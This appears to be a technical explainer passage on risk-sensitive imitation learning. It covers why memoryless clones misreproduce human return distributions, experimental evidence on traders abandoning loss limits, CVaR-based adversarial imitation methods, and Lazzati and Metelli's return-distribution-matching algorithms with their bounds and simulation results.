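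An imitator can reproduce a gambler's distribution of final winnings without remembering the order of wins and losses, by making some choices at random. For example, there are three equally likely ways to be 1 dollar ahead after three bets: win-win-loss, win-loss-win and loss-win-win. Suppose a gambler reaches that point by all three routes, and stops only if the loss came last. An imitator that stops there with probability 1/3 produces the same distribution of final winnings, if it also matches the gambler's later choices on average, because the odds of future bets don't depend on the order of past results.

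A plan that uses the coin can even do better than every plan based on the betting history alone, because under cumulative prospect theory a mixture of two outcome distributions can be better than either one. The benefit may be tiny, though. In Barberis's five-bet example, Hu and colleagues found that the best plan uses the coin at only two points, where it stops with probabilities of about 1% and 4%.

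### Plans that people abandon

In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (2023), Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues found a similar reversal in real behaviour. They studied 187,521 customers of an online brokerage who traded mostly on currency movements. To open a position, traders had to set a loss and a gain at which it would close automatically, but they could change either limit later.

Of the traders, 46% most often planned to allow a larger gain than loss, while 32% most often planned the opposite. Among positions, the figures were 39% and 34%. After losses, traders most often moved the loss limit further away, and after gains, they most often sold before reaching the gain limit. Including the effect of borrowed money, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.9 percentage points larger than its loss limit and closed with a loss limit 5.5 points larger than its gain limit.

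Traders may have changed their plans because they learned something about the market. To rule this out, Heimer and colleagues offered 295 people fair 50-cent bets with known odds. People in one group could make a single bet. Those in a second group received 13 dollars and could make up to 26 bets, stopping at any time. Those in the third group were offered the same 26 bets but first had to set limits they couldn't change.

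Of the 94 people who set binding limits and then started betting, 84% chose a tighter limit on losses than on gains. On average, they planned to stop after losing $4.20 or winning $7.99. But in the group without limits, people were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first bet than after winning it. Chance decided the first result, so this difference can't be due to preexisting differences between winners and losers.

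Merkle and colleagues found no increase in risk-taking after paper losses with even odds. This seems to conflict with Heimer's result, but the experiments measured different things. Merkle's participants chose how much to stake on one final bet, while Heimer's decided whether to continue when up to 25 bets remained. People might chase losses by betting for longer without raising their stakes.

Heimer and colleagues tested several theories against their results, and cumulative prospect theory fitted best. Ordinary expected utility theory fitted poorly, because people who maximise expected utility and know the odds have no reason to abandon their plans. A utility function that takes accumulated reward as an input may therefore predict some of these people's actions, but it can't explain both what they planned and what they did.

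### Should an imitator copy the plan or the behaviour?

Suppose a trader plans to sell after a 10% loss, but moves the limit to 15% once the loss reaches 10%. An imitator that follows the plan sells at 10%, while one that copies the trader's behaviour keeps holding. Each reproduces part of the trader's attitude to risk.

To follow the trader's plan, an imitator needs both original limits and the gain or loss so far. The brokerage recorded the limits, but most recordings of behaviour contain only actions, and it may be impossible to infer an abandoned plan from those. To copy the trader's actual behaviour, the imitator needs the gain or loss measured from the trader's reference point, and perhaps the time left.

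Behavioural cloning copies the behaviour by default, as does an imitator that matches the return distribution in the recordings. In the brokerage data, traders' planned and actual returns were skewed in opposite directions. The plans implied a few large gains and many small losses, but the actual returns included a few very large losses.

Heimer and colleagues argue that the plan is the better guide to what people want. Participants were 13 percentage points more likely to start betting when they could bind themselves to a plan, which suggests that some foresaw they might not keep to one otherwise. In a further experiment, 160 people played the first round and then stated the most they were willing to win or lose in total. Whether they had just won or lost, they set a higher limit for gains than for losses, as the planners had.

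Participants in the further experiment were asked for limits, as in the planning task, so the results may show only that people give similar answers to similar questions. People might still sincerely prefer to continue after losing, and it isn't obvious that an earlier preference should overrule a later one.

Whether an imitator should copy a person's plan or their actual behaviour depends on its purpose. A simulation of how traders will react to a falling market should copy their behaviour, including how they abandon their plans. An AI agent that trades on someone's behalf has more reason to follow the plan, because the person may be delegating partly to avoid chasing losses. Limits that people can override don't prevent loss chasing. When Heimer and colleagues let participants continue past their own limits, 81% of those who reached one did so.

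## What goes wrong when the imitator sees only the current state?

In most imitation methods, the imitator sees only the current state, and sometimes the time, even when the demonstrator is human. The usual justification is the theorem that every policy has a Markov counterpart with the same occupancy measure. Lazzati and Metelli credit this theorem to Martin Puterman's 1994 book on Markov decision processes.

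### The theorem behind memoryless imitation

Let $d_h(s,a)$ be the demonstrator's occupancy measure for action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. The matching Markov policy takes each action as often as the demonstrator does in that state at that step, averaged over all the histories that lead there:

$$\tilde\pi_h(a\mid s)=\frac{d_h(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}d_h(s,a')}.$$

The proof is by induction on the step $h$. Both policies start with the same distribution over states. If they have the same probability of being in each state at step $h$, the formula ensures that they also have the same probability of taking each action there. The proof assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the two policies also have the same probability of being in each state at step $h+1$. It places no limit on what the demonstrator can remember.

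Since $\mathbb{E}[G]=\sum_h\sum_{s,a} d_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a)$, the two policies have the same mean return under every reward function $r$. This matters because the imitator usually doesn't know the demonstrator's reward function. A memoryless copy is therefore as good as the original to a demonstrator who cares only about the mean. Conversely, if two policies differ in how often they take some action in some state at some step, a reward function that is nonzero only for that action, state and step gives them different means. Matching the mean under every reward function therefore requires matching the occupancy measure.

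*Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) traces a proof of the discounted version to work by Borkar in 1988, although Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, believed that nobody had formally proved it before them. They add an extension to undiscounted tasks, with the exact condition under which the theorem holds.

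They also give an example of what the theorem leaves out. An agent in a single state can continue or stop. Suppose the demonstrator always continues nine times, earning 1 euro each time, and then stops. Laroche and colleagues count total visits to each state-action pair without recording when they happen, so their Markov policy can't depend on the step number. It matches the demonstrator's counts on average by stopping with probability 1/10 at every step. Both earn 9 euros on average, but the imitator stops immediately with nothing in 10% of episodes and earns 20 euros or more in 12%. Giving the imitator the step number would fix this, but it wouldn't help in the wallet game, where the missing information is a sum of money.

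The variance of the return shows where the information goes missing. If $R_h$ is the reward at step $h$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(G)=\sum_h \mathrm{Var}(R_h)+2\sum_{h<k}\mathrm{Cov}(R_h,R_k).$$

The occupancy measure determines how each reward is distributed on its own, and therefore the first sum, but not the covariances, which measure whether large rewards tend to follow large or small ones. A demonstrator who adjusts to past winnings changes exactly these covariances, which don't affect the mean.

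If the demonstrator's policy is already Markov, averaging over histories gives back the same policy, and the imitator reproduces the whole return distribution. The problem arises only when the demonstrator responds to information that the state and time don't include.

### Cloning the person with the wallet

A Markov clone trained on unlimited recordings of the wallet game still gambles half the time, whatever the wallet holds. The table compares the clone with the person, who gambles only with a full wallet, and with a policy that never gambles.

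| | Person | Markov clone | Always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return in euros | 562.50 | 562.50 | 550 |
| Chance of ending with nothing | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 515 | 503 | 500 |
| Average of the worst quarter | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Average of the worst half | 50 | 62.50 | 50 |
| Expected square-root utility | 19.92 | 19.59 | 19.74 |
| Equally good sure amount | 397 | 384 | 390 |

The clone sometimes ends with nothing, but by two other measures it is less risky than the person. Its returns have a slightly lower standard deviation, and the worst half of them have a higher average. The person gambles only after winning 1,000 euros, and the gamble pays more on average than the safe option, so their second reward tends to be larger when the first was large. This positive covariance increases the variance of the person's returns, and the clone's rewards lack it. Someone who checked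 only the clone's variance would conclude that it was a little more cautious than the person.

Measured by the person's square-root utility, the clone loses the equivalent of 13 euros, while a policy that always plays safe loses 7. Both policies choose differently from the person in half of all episodes. But the clone makes half of its mistakes with an empty wallet, where gambling loses the person more utility than playing safe does with a full one.

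More recordings don't help, and the usual checks don't reveal the problem, because the clone gambles in *offer* exactly as often as the person does and earns the same average amount. To notice it, someone would have to compare the totals at the end of each episode, or look at the second choice separately for each wallet. An observer trying to infer the person's motives could also mistake the even split for indifference.

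Laroche and colleagues prove that the matching Markov policy can produce every sequence of states and actions that the demonstrator produces. But it may also produce sequences that the demonstrator never would. In the wallet game, it sometimes ends with 0, 150 or 1,050 euros, amounts the person never ends with.

Pooling recordings from several people can cause the same problem, even if each person follows a Markov policy. Suppose people face the choice between 50 euros and the toss for 150 twice in a row. One person always takes the 50 and another always gambles, and each supplies half of the recordings. Half of the recorded totals are exactly 100 euros. A Markov clone can't remember its first choice, which would show whose behaviour to follow in the second, so it chooses either action with equal probability at each offer. It therefore ends with exactly 100 euros in only a quarter of episodes,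 though its mean is still correct at 125 euros.

### When every Markov policy is equally far off

Mixing the two actions differently might not improve the return distribution. Lazzati and Metelli prove that in one three-step task, every Markov policy's return distribution is at least 0.5 from the demonstrator's in Wasserstein distance.

Their task is essentially Mannor and Tsitsiklis's variance example without the option to stop. The demonstrator first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a final reward of 1 after a 0, or 0 after a 1, so the return is always 1.

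Suppose a Markov policy takes the final 0 with probability $q$. Its return is 0 with probability $q/2$, 1 with probability $1/2$, and 2 with probability $(1-q)/2$. Between 0 and 1, the policy's cumulative distribution function is at $q/2$ and the demonstrator's is at 0. Between 1 and 2, the policy's is at $(1+q)/2$ and the demonstrator's is at 1. The Wasserstein distance is therefore

$$\frac q2+\left(1-\frac{1+q}{2}\right)=\frac12,$$

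whatever $q$ is. Changing $q$ only exchanges returns that are too low for returns that are too high.

This demonstrator is unusual because they turn down a free reward to hit a target. Someone with an increasing utility function would always take the final 1, and an imitator could copy that Markov policy perfectly. The proposition therefore doesn't show that memory matters for people who prefer more money to less.

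The wallet game shows that it does. Suppose a Markov policy gambles with probability $p$. The two options are 75 euros apart and each wallet occurs half the time, so gambling with an empty wallet contributes $37.5p$ to the distance, and playing safe with a full one contributes $37.5(1-p)$. The distance is therefore 37.50 euros for every $p$, so no Markov policy reproduces the person's return distribution better than the clone. Lazzati and Metelli scale rewards so that a single step pays at most 1. On that scale the distance is only 0.0375, so copying this more ordinary demonstrator loses much less than copying theirs.

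### Adding CVaR to adversarial imitation

Before return distribution matching, two groups tried to make imitators sensitive to risk by adding CVaR to generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016, trains two neural networks against each other. The discriminator learns to tell the imitator's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's, while the imitator's policy learns to make this as difficult as possible. If training succeeds fully, the imitator's occupancy measure matches the demonstrator's.

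Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL*, observed that imitators trained with GAIL had very bad episodes more often than their demonstrators. Their remedy, risk-averse imitation learning, treats the discriminator's output as a cost and penalises the CVaR of the total cost of an episode. Let $D$ be the discriminator's estimate that a pair came from the imitator. The objective is

$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log D]+\mathbb{E}_E[\log(1-D)]-H(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C_D^\pi).$$

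The first two terms average over the imitator's and the demonstrator's pairs, and $H(\pi)$ encourages some randomness in the policy. RAIL adds the last term. $C_D^\pi$ is the total cost of one of the imitator's episodes, and CVaR here averages the highest fraction $\alpha$ of these costs.

The demonstrator's CVaR doesn't appear in the formula. RAIL reduces the risk of bad episodes whatever the demonstrator's attitude to risk, and Santara and colleagues state this as their aim. They tested it on five simulated control tasks, with 18 to 240 demonstrations per task. The table gives the average return in the worst 10% of episodes, so higher is better.

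| Task | Demonstrator | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −6.3 | −13.3 | −9.4 |
| Hopper | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
| Walker | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
| Humanoid | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

RAIL did better than GAIL in every task and better than the demonstrator in three, which is good if the goal is to prevent accidents. But neither reproduced the demonstrator's attitude to risk in Hopper, where RAIL's result was 39% too high and GAIL's was 50% too low. Each figure is also an average of only five episodes out of 50. The demonstrators themselves were neural networks trained on the ordinary reward, with no particular attitude to risk for an imitator to copy.

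In *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) used the same GAIL code and didn't see it perform so badly. They also point out that these tasks are deterministic, so the only randomness comes from the policies. The bad episodes in the table therefore probably reflect poor control more than a willingness to take risks.

Their own method, RS-GAIL, does use the demonstrator's CVaR. If $C^\pi$ and $C^E$ are the total costs of the imitator and the demonstrator, the goal is

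$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[C^\pi]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C^\pi)\le\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C^E).$$

The imitator has no access to the true costs, so the method searches for cost functions under which the imitator does worse than the demonstrator on a weighted sum of mean and CVaR. It then trains the imitator to close the gap. The constraint requires only that the imitator do no worse than the demonstrator, so an imitator can satisfy it by being more cautious.

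Lacotte and colleagues motivate their method with a theorem about imperfect matching. If the occupancy measures can differ by $\delta$ in Wasserstein distance, the CVaRs can differ by at least $\delta/\alpha$ in the worst case, or $20\delta$ at $\alpha=0.05$. They consider only policies that depend on the current state, so a perfect match would make the CVaRs equal. If the demonstrator's actions also depend on history, the CVaRs may differ even with a perfect match. The person with the wallet and the Markov clone have identical occupancy measures, but the averages over the worst quarter of their outcomes differ by 25 euros.

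Lazzati and Metelli object that CVaR at one level captures too little. They also point out that both methods output Markov policies, which generally can't solve such a problem optimally. The wallet game illustrates both objections. Suppose the imitator knows the rewards and maximises its mean return while keeping its CVaR at least as high as the person's.

| CVaR level | Best Markov policy | Best policy that sees the wallet |
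|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | always safe | safe with 0, gamble with 1,000 |
| 0.5 | always gamble | always gamble |

At level 0.25, any chance of gambling with an empty wallet would bring the CVaR below the person's 50 euros. A Markov imitator therefore has to play safe every time, while one that sees the wallet copies the person exactly. At level 0.5, always gambling has a CVaR of 75 euros and the highest possible mean, so it is the best policy with or without memory. Even an imitator that sees the wallet then fails to copy the person, because the objective is wrong.

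Lacotte and colleagues added noise to the actions in two classic control tasks, CartPole and Pendulum, and to the costs in Hopper and Walker. They trained each method 10 times on 100 demonstrations, with a different random seed each time. The table gives the average return in the worst 30% of episodes, averaged over the last 100 policies in each run, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Demonstrator | GAIL | RAIL | RS-GAIL |
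|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 294 | 109 ± 36 | 163 ± 19 | 208 ± 17 |
| Pendulum | −401 | −1,495 ± 46 | −1,527 ± 56 | −1,419 ± 58 |
| Hopper | 5,590 | 4,913 ± 231 | 5,141 ± 215 | 5,202 ± 222 |
| Walker | 6,440 | 5,341 ± 352 | 6,012 ± 215 | 6,111 ± 202 |

RS-GAIL had the highest figure of the three methods in every task, but its interval overlaps RAIL's in all but CartPole. Lacotte and colleagues report a significant advantage for RS-GAIL when they keep only the ten best of the last 100 policies, though even then RAIL scored slightly higher in Hopper on the weighted sum of mean and CVaR. The worst episodes were also harder to match than the average. In CartPole, RS-GAIL achieved 96% of the demonstrator's mean return but only 71% of the demonstrator's average return in the worst 30% of episodes.

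These experiments can't show how much an imitator loses by ignoring the past, because the demonstrators ignored it too. In CartPole and Pendulum, Lacotte and colleagues trained the demonstrators with a method that optimises CVaR over Markov policies. In Hopper and Walker, they trained them with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on noise-free versions of the tasks. RAIL and RS-GAIL are better seen as early attempts to control bad outcomes in imitation than as tests of whether an imitator can copy a human's attitude to risk.

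### The case for ignoring the past

Muni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters when Modeling Human Behavior using Imitation Learning?*, argue that standard imitation learning assumes demonstrators maximise their mean return and follow Markov policies, and that behavioural economics contradicts both assumptions. They examine which policies are optimal under risk-sensitive criteria and conclude that standard methods can't capture all of them. They call for new methods that allow for both risk attitudes and dependence on the past, though Lazzati and Metelli note that the paper doesn't offer one.

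The two assumptions can fail separately. Someone with exponential utility is averse to risk but can follow a Markov policy, while the people who paused before opening the robot's drawer acted in a way that depended on the past for reasons unrelated to risk. The evidence on how people react to gains and losses is mixed. It is enough to show that a Markov clone is unreliable, but not to predict how the clone will go wrong.

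Markov policies nevertheless have practical advantages, such as needing less data. Suppose an imitator uses 1,000 recordings to estimate how often someone gambles in a given state. The standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points. If it divides the recordings evenly among ten levels of accumulated reward, the standard error at each level can be as high as 5 points. When the person doesn't respond to accumulated reward, tracking it adds uncertainty without making the imitation more accurate. In Lazzati and Metelli's simulations with a Markov demonstrator, ordinary cloning did best.

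Markov policies are also easier to train. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, acknowledge that the best policy for CVaR generally depends on history, but search among Markov policies for simplicity. They note that adding accumulated reward to the state in the standard way leaves the agent with no reward until the end of the episode. They also note that a related method for value-at-risk, which tracks a changing risk level, requires accurate estimates of both a policy and its quantiles, which are hard to learn with neural networks.

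Their algorithm improves on an earlier one that learns only from the worst episodes in each batch, by adding a term that also learns from the good ones. They tested it on three tasks, with 10 training runs each:

- In a maze, the shortest route passes through a cell with a very noisy reward, and a longer route avoids it.
- In LunarLander, a spacecraft receives an extra random reward, with a mean of zero, if it lands on the right-hand side.
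- In InvertedPendulum, an agent balances a pole and receives random rewards, again with a mean of zero, whenever it moves too far to the right.

The new algorithm learned to take the long route, land almost always on the left, and keep the pendulum out of the noisy area. No other tested method learned cautious behaviour as reliably across all three tasks.

However, remembering the past has little or no value in these tasks. In the maze, every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent enters the noisy cell, so the time determines the accumulated reward when the agent chooses a route. The same is true of a pendulum that has stayed out of the noisy area. In LunarLander, zero-mean noise can never reduce the expected amount by which the return falls below a fixed threshold. If the two sides are otherwise equally good, landing on the left, which avoids the noise, is therefore at least as good for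 CVaR, whatever the agent has collected so far. Luo and Delage modified the tasks to make cautious behaviour easy to recognise, and left out Ant and HalfCheetah because it wasn't clear what caution would mean there.

One of the competing methods did use accumulated reward, and it failed to learn a reasonable policy in the maze and in LunarLander. Luo and Delage suspect that a network with this input was hard to train. But the method used accumulated reward only to decide how much credit each reward should get, and its policy was still Markov, so we can't infer much from its failure about policies that use accumulated reward to choose actions.

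Luo and Delage's agents also optimise a known objective, whereas an imitator has to reproduce someone's choices. A Markov policy can score close to the best possible and still be a poor copy. In the wallet game, a policy that always plays safe gives a person with square-root utility only slightly less expected utility than the best policy, but it makes the wrong choice every time the wallet is full.

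## How does behavioural cloning work once accumulated reward is an input?

The Markov clone in the wallet game goes wrong because it averages the person's choices over empty and full wallets. In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026), Lazzati and Metelli instead average the choices separately for each amount of accumulated reward. Their method doesn't require knowing the person's utility function or why the person reacts to past rewards.

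### Averaging over histories with the same total

The imitator chooses its action from the state $s$, the step $h$ and the accumulated reward $g$, like a planner in the augmented process. Let $G_h$ be the reward that the demonstrator has collected before step $h$. The imitator takes each action with probability

$$\pi_h(a\mid s,g)=\frac{P(s_h=s,\;G_h=g,\;a_h=a)}{P(s_h=s,\;G_h=g)},$$

where the probabilities on the right describe the demonstrator. This is how often the demonstrator takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ with exactly $g$ collected.

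For example, suppose someone can reach the third of three bets with 100 euros by winning only the first bet or only the second. They take the third bet if they won the first, and stop if they won the second. If they won the first bet in 60% of the cases where they arrive with 100 euros, the imitator takes the third bet with probability 0.6 whenever it arrives with 100 euros, whichever bet it won.

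Lazzati and Metelli prove that this policy has exactly the same return distribution as the demonstrator. The proof repeats the induction behind the theorem about occupancy measures, with the total as part of the state. Suppose the imitator is as likely as the demonstrator to be in each combination of state and total at step $h$. Then, by the formula, it is also as likely to take each action there. The reward and the chances of each next state depend only on the state, action and step, so the probabilities of each combination also match at step $h+1$. After the last step the total is the return, so the return distributions are the same.

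Like that theorem, the result holds regardless of what the demonstrator remembers. The model has no random rewards, but it can represent a coin toss by treating heads and tails as separate states, each with a fixed reward.

In the wallet game, the recordings now contain two situations. *Offer* with 0 is always labelled "safe", and *offer* with 1,000 is always labelled "risky". The clone learns to play safe with 0 and gamble with 1,000, which reduces its distance from the person's return distribution from 37.50 euros to zero. It needs only one example of each situation, and ten recordings include both with a probability of 99.8%.

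### What a small distance guarantees

With limited data the match is only approximate, so the choice of distance matters. A small Wasserstein distance keeps the mean and CVaR close, as explained earlier. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and an episode has $H$ steps, it also limits the difference in variance to at most $4H$ times the distance.

Lazzati and Metelli consider a stricter measure, total variation, which compares the probability of each exact return. Under this measure, always receiving 50 euros is as different from always receiving 49.99 as from always receiving nothing. They prove that the number of recordings an imitator needs can then grow exponentially with the horizon. In one task with 11 states and 10 steps, almost a billion recordings leave an expected error of at least 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, even if the imitator knows the rewards and the transition probabilities.

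The Wasserstein distance counts near misses as small errors, which is reasonable for most people but not for someone with a target. If a person needs 150 euros and always gets exactly that, an imitator that always gets 149 is 1 euro away by this measure, even though it never gets the amount the person needs.

### Rounding the total

There can be as many exact totals as histories, so Lazzati and Metelli round rewards to the nearest multiple of a grid size $\theta$, as a planner would. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total then takes at most about $H/\theta$ different values.

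The policy built from rounded totals provably has a return distribution within $H\theta$ of the demonstrator's. Rounding changes each reward by at most $\theta/2$, so it changes a return over $H$ steps by at most $H\theta/2$. If the rewards really were the rounded ones, the imitator's return distribution would match the demonstrator's exactly. Going back to the true rewards moves each distribution by at most $H\theta/2$, so the two end up at most $H\theta$ apart.

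Suppose an episode has 20 steps that each pay up to 100 euros, and the distance may not exceed 10 euros. A grid size of 50 cents is then fine enough, and the imitator has to distinguish at most 4,001 totals. The bound holds even if the demonstrator changes their behaviour abruptly between two grid points, because it does not depend on how the demonstrator responds to the total.

### Learning from the actions or from the returns

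Lazzati and Metelli turn this into two algorithms. RS-BC, short for risk-sensitive behaviour cloning, needs only the recordings and the rewards:

1. Round the rewards, and calculate the accumulated reward at every step of every recording.
2. For each combination of step, state and total, count how often the demonstrator took each action.
3. Divide by the number of times that combination occurred. If it never occurred, give every action the same probability.

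This is ordinary behavioural cloning with one more input.

RS-KT (risk-sensitive imitation with known transitions) learns from the returns instead. It adds up the rounded rewards in each complete recording and uses the fraction of recordings with each total to estimate the demonstrator's return distribution. It then searches for the policy whose return distribution is closest to this estimate.

Backward dynamic programming can't do that search, since the best choice in one state may depend on the choice in another. RS-KT uses a linear program, which solves for all states and steps together. The unknowns are the probabilities $d_h(s,g,a)$ of being in state $s$ with total $g$ at step $h$ and taking action $a$. Linear equations require that the probability flowing into each combination of state and total equals the probability flowing out. The probabilities at the last step determine the return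 distribution, and the program minimises the Wasserstein distance between this distribution and the estimate. That distance is a sum of absolute differences between the two cumulative distribution functions, which a linear program can handle with one extra variable per grid point. Dividing $d_h(s,g,a)$ by its sum over actions gives the policy.

The algorithms come with very different guarantees. Let $S$ and $A$ be the numbers of states and actions. To come within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's return distribution with probability $1-\delta$, RS-BC needs at most a number of recordings of the order of

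$$\frac{S\,H^6}{\epsilon^3}\,\ln\frac1\delta\left(A+\ln\frac1\delta\right),$$

ignoring further logarithmic factors, while RS-KT needs at most about

$$\frac{2H^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac2\delta .$$

RS-KT's bound doesn't depend on the number of states or actions, because the algorithm estimates only one distribution. RS-BC has to estimate action probabilities for every combination of step, state and total, and a finer grid creates more combinations, which adds a factor of $1/\epsilon$. For ordinary cloning, Lazzati and Metelli cite a bound of the order of $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ from Foster, Block and Misra (2024). Lazzati and Metelli suspect that the extra $1/\epsilon$ is unavoidable and that $H^6$ may be too pessimistic, but they haven't proved either.

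With all the constants included, the bounds are hard to use as practical advice. For two states, two actions, five steps, a distance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, RS-KT's bound is about 18,400 recordings and RS-BC's is about 50 trillion. In simulations of tasks this size, RS-BC's average distance was below 0.1 with 20 recordings. Because the bounds cover the worst possible task, they are consistent with this result but don't show which algorithm to prefer for an ordinary task.

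### Results on random tasks

Lazzati and Metelli ran simulations on 50 random tasks, each with its own demonstrator. In the main test, every task had two states, two actions and five steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a grid size of 0.05. For each task and dataset size, they drew three sets of recordings. They compared their algorithms with ordinary cloning and with MIMIC-MD, an existing method that is given the transition probabilities but produces Markov policies. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between each method's return distribution and the demonstrator's.

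| Recordings | RS-BC | RS-KT | Ordinary cloning | MIMIC-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.081 | 0.095 | 0.099 | 0.127 |
| 80 | 0.038 | 0.049 | 0.076 | 0.086 |
| 300 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.072 | 0.074 |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.019 | 0.069 | 0.070 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.068 | 0.068 |

If a step can pay at most 1,000 euros, ordinary cloning is 68 euros away after 10,000 recordings and RS-BC is 5 euros away. Ordinary cloning barely improves after the first few hundred recordings, as one would expect if its remaining error comes from not having the accumulated reward as an input. Its error varied a lot between tasks, with a reported spread of 0.058, almost as large as the average. Ignoring the accumulated reward must therefore have added very little error in some tasks.

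Ordinary cloning also isn't designed to match return distributions, so some other Markov policy might have come closer. Lazzati and Metelli couldn't check this, because finding the best Markov policy doesn't seem to reduce to a linear program or any other convex problem. The gap in the table therefore measures the benefit of switching from ordinary cloning to RS-BC, which may be larger than the benefit of memory alone.

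They also varied the tasks and the grid. These are the distances after 10,000 recordings:

| Variation | RS-BC | RS-KT | Ordinary cloning | MIMIC-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| Grid that fits the rewards exactly | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Coarse grid, size 0.5 | 0.022 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| Markov demonstrators | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
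| 20 steps | 0.012 | 0.041 | 0.151 | 0.150 |
| 50 states, 5 actions | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| 300 states, 5 actions | 0.166 | not run | 0.174 | not run |

With Markov demonstrators, ordinary cloning did slightly better than RS-BC for every number of recordings. The difference was largest with 20 recordings, when ordinary cloning had an error of 0.085 and RS-BC had an error of 0.102. Tracking a total that the demonstrator ignores therefore increases the error slightly, and the increase shrinks with more recordings. In the main test, an imitator that ignored the total had a much larger error, and more recordings didn't remove it. Someone with plenty of recordings who doesn't know whether the demonstrator reacts to past rewards should probably include the total.

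The coarse grid hurt RS-KT much more than RS-BC, and the wallet game illustrates why. If 1,000 euros counts as 1, a grid size of 0.5 rounds the prizes of 50 and 150 euros to zero. RS-BC still distinguishes an empty wallet from a full one and copies the person perfectly. RS-KT's estimate is that half of the returns are 0 and half are 1, which would be the same whatever the person chose. Every policy therefore fits the estimate equally well, including one that gambles with an empty wallet and plays safe with a full one. That policy is 75 euros from the person's return distribution, twice as far as the Markov clone is.

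Lazzati and Metelli describe RS-KT's measured error of 0.106 on the coarse grid as close to the worst case, which they put at about 0.2. But with five steps and a grid size of 0.5, their formula $H\theta/2$ gives a worst case of 1.25, far above the measured error.

RS-BC also did at least as well as RS-KT when there was no rounding error, despite its much weaker guarantee. One likely reason is that RS-KT can't separate the demonstrator's choices from their luck. If the demonstrator won unusually often by luck in the recordings, RS-KT searches for a policy that reproduces those returns. RS-BC copies the demonstrator's actions without trying to match the recorded returns.

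Lazzati and Metelli meant the 300-state test to show RS-KT's advantage in large tasks. On a grid of size 0.05, the linear program would have had about 750,000 unknowns, so they measured only how well RS-KT's first step estimates the demonstrator's return distribution. The error in this estimate fell from 0.169 with 20 recordings to 0.008 with 10,000. They argue that RS-KT's own error would be at most twice this, but that leaves out rounding, which can be important. With 50 states and a grid that didn't fit the rewards exactly, RS-KT did no better than ordinary cloning. In a separate test with 20 states and a grid that did fit, it beat ordinary cloning from 300 recordings onwards.

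RS-BC's distance barely changed in the 300-state test, from 0.169 with 20 recordings to 0.166 with 10,000. Lazzati and Metelli take this as evidence that RS-BC needs far more data. But ordinary cloning didn't improve either, and a shortage of data doesn't explain that very well. Each state appears about 33 times per step on average with 10,000 recordings and 300 states, but only 20 times with 1,000 recordings and 50 states, where ordinary cloning's distance was 0.024. Something else about the larger tasks may have made them hard.

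None of these demonstrators had an attitude to risk. Lazzati and Metelli created a history-dependent demonstrator by using a random formula to convert past states and actions into 16 numbers, which then set the probabilities of the next action. This is a fair test of the theorem, which covers every kind of demonstrator, but people's reactions to gains and losses are presumably less arbitrary. A workshop version of the paper, *Reformulating Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, gives finance as its motivating example but also reports only simulations. Nobody has yet shown that RS-BC copies a human's risk attitude better than ordinary cloning does.

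### When nobody has written down the reward

An imitator can only add up rewards that it can observe. RS-BC needs rewards only for the points the demonstrator visited, which the recordings can include, as a brokerage's records would. The imitator must also see its own rewards when it acts, so that it can keep its total up to date. RS-KT needs more, because its linear program requires the reward for every action in every state.

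Requiring accumulated reward as an input rules out many uses of imitation learning. People often record demonstrations because they can't specify the reward. For example, a recording of a driver trading speed against comfort and safety doesn't include a running total of reward.

Lazzati and Metelli also study the case where the reward is unknown. The imitator then has to match the demonstrator's return distribution under every possible reward function. They prove that, if the transition probabilities are known, this takes surprisingly few recordings, on the order of $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$. But the proof assumes a solver that can search all history-dependent policies and check each against all reward functions, and they have no practical algorithm for this. Accumulated reward no longer simplifies the search, because each reward function needs its own running total.

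If the imitator knows only that the true reward is one of $d$ candidates, it can keep a separate total for each. The number of combinations of totals grows exponentially with $d$, and so does RS-BC's bound on the number of recordings, which contains $1/\epsilon^{2+d}$ in place of $1/\epsilon^3$. RS-KT's bound grows only with the logarithm of $d$, but the size of its linear program grows exponentially. If the reward is instead a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and fuel use, with unknown weights, the imitator can keep a running sum of each feature. Lazzati and Metelli's outline of this method lets the weights change at every step, but the sums determine the return only if the weights stay the same.

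Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the opposite approach and infer the reward from the demonstrations. They allow the reward for a given state and action to be random, and learn its whole distribution. They object that a distance between return distributions doesn't capture the idea that the demonstrator should do better than the learner. This is a serious problem when inferring a reward, because a reward of zero everywhere would give all policies the same return distribution and make every distance zero, so a small distance alone can't identify the right reward. The objection is weaker when the reward is known and the aim is only to copy the demonstrator.

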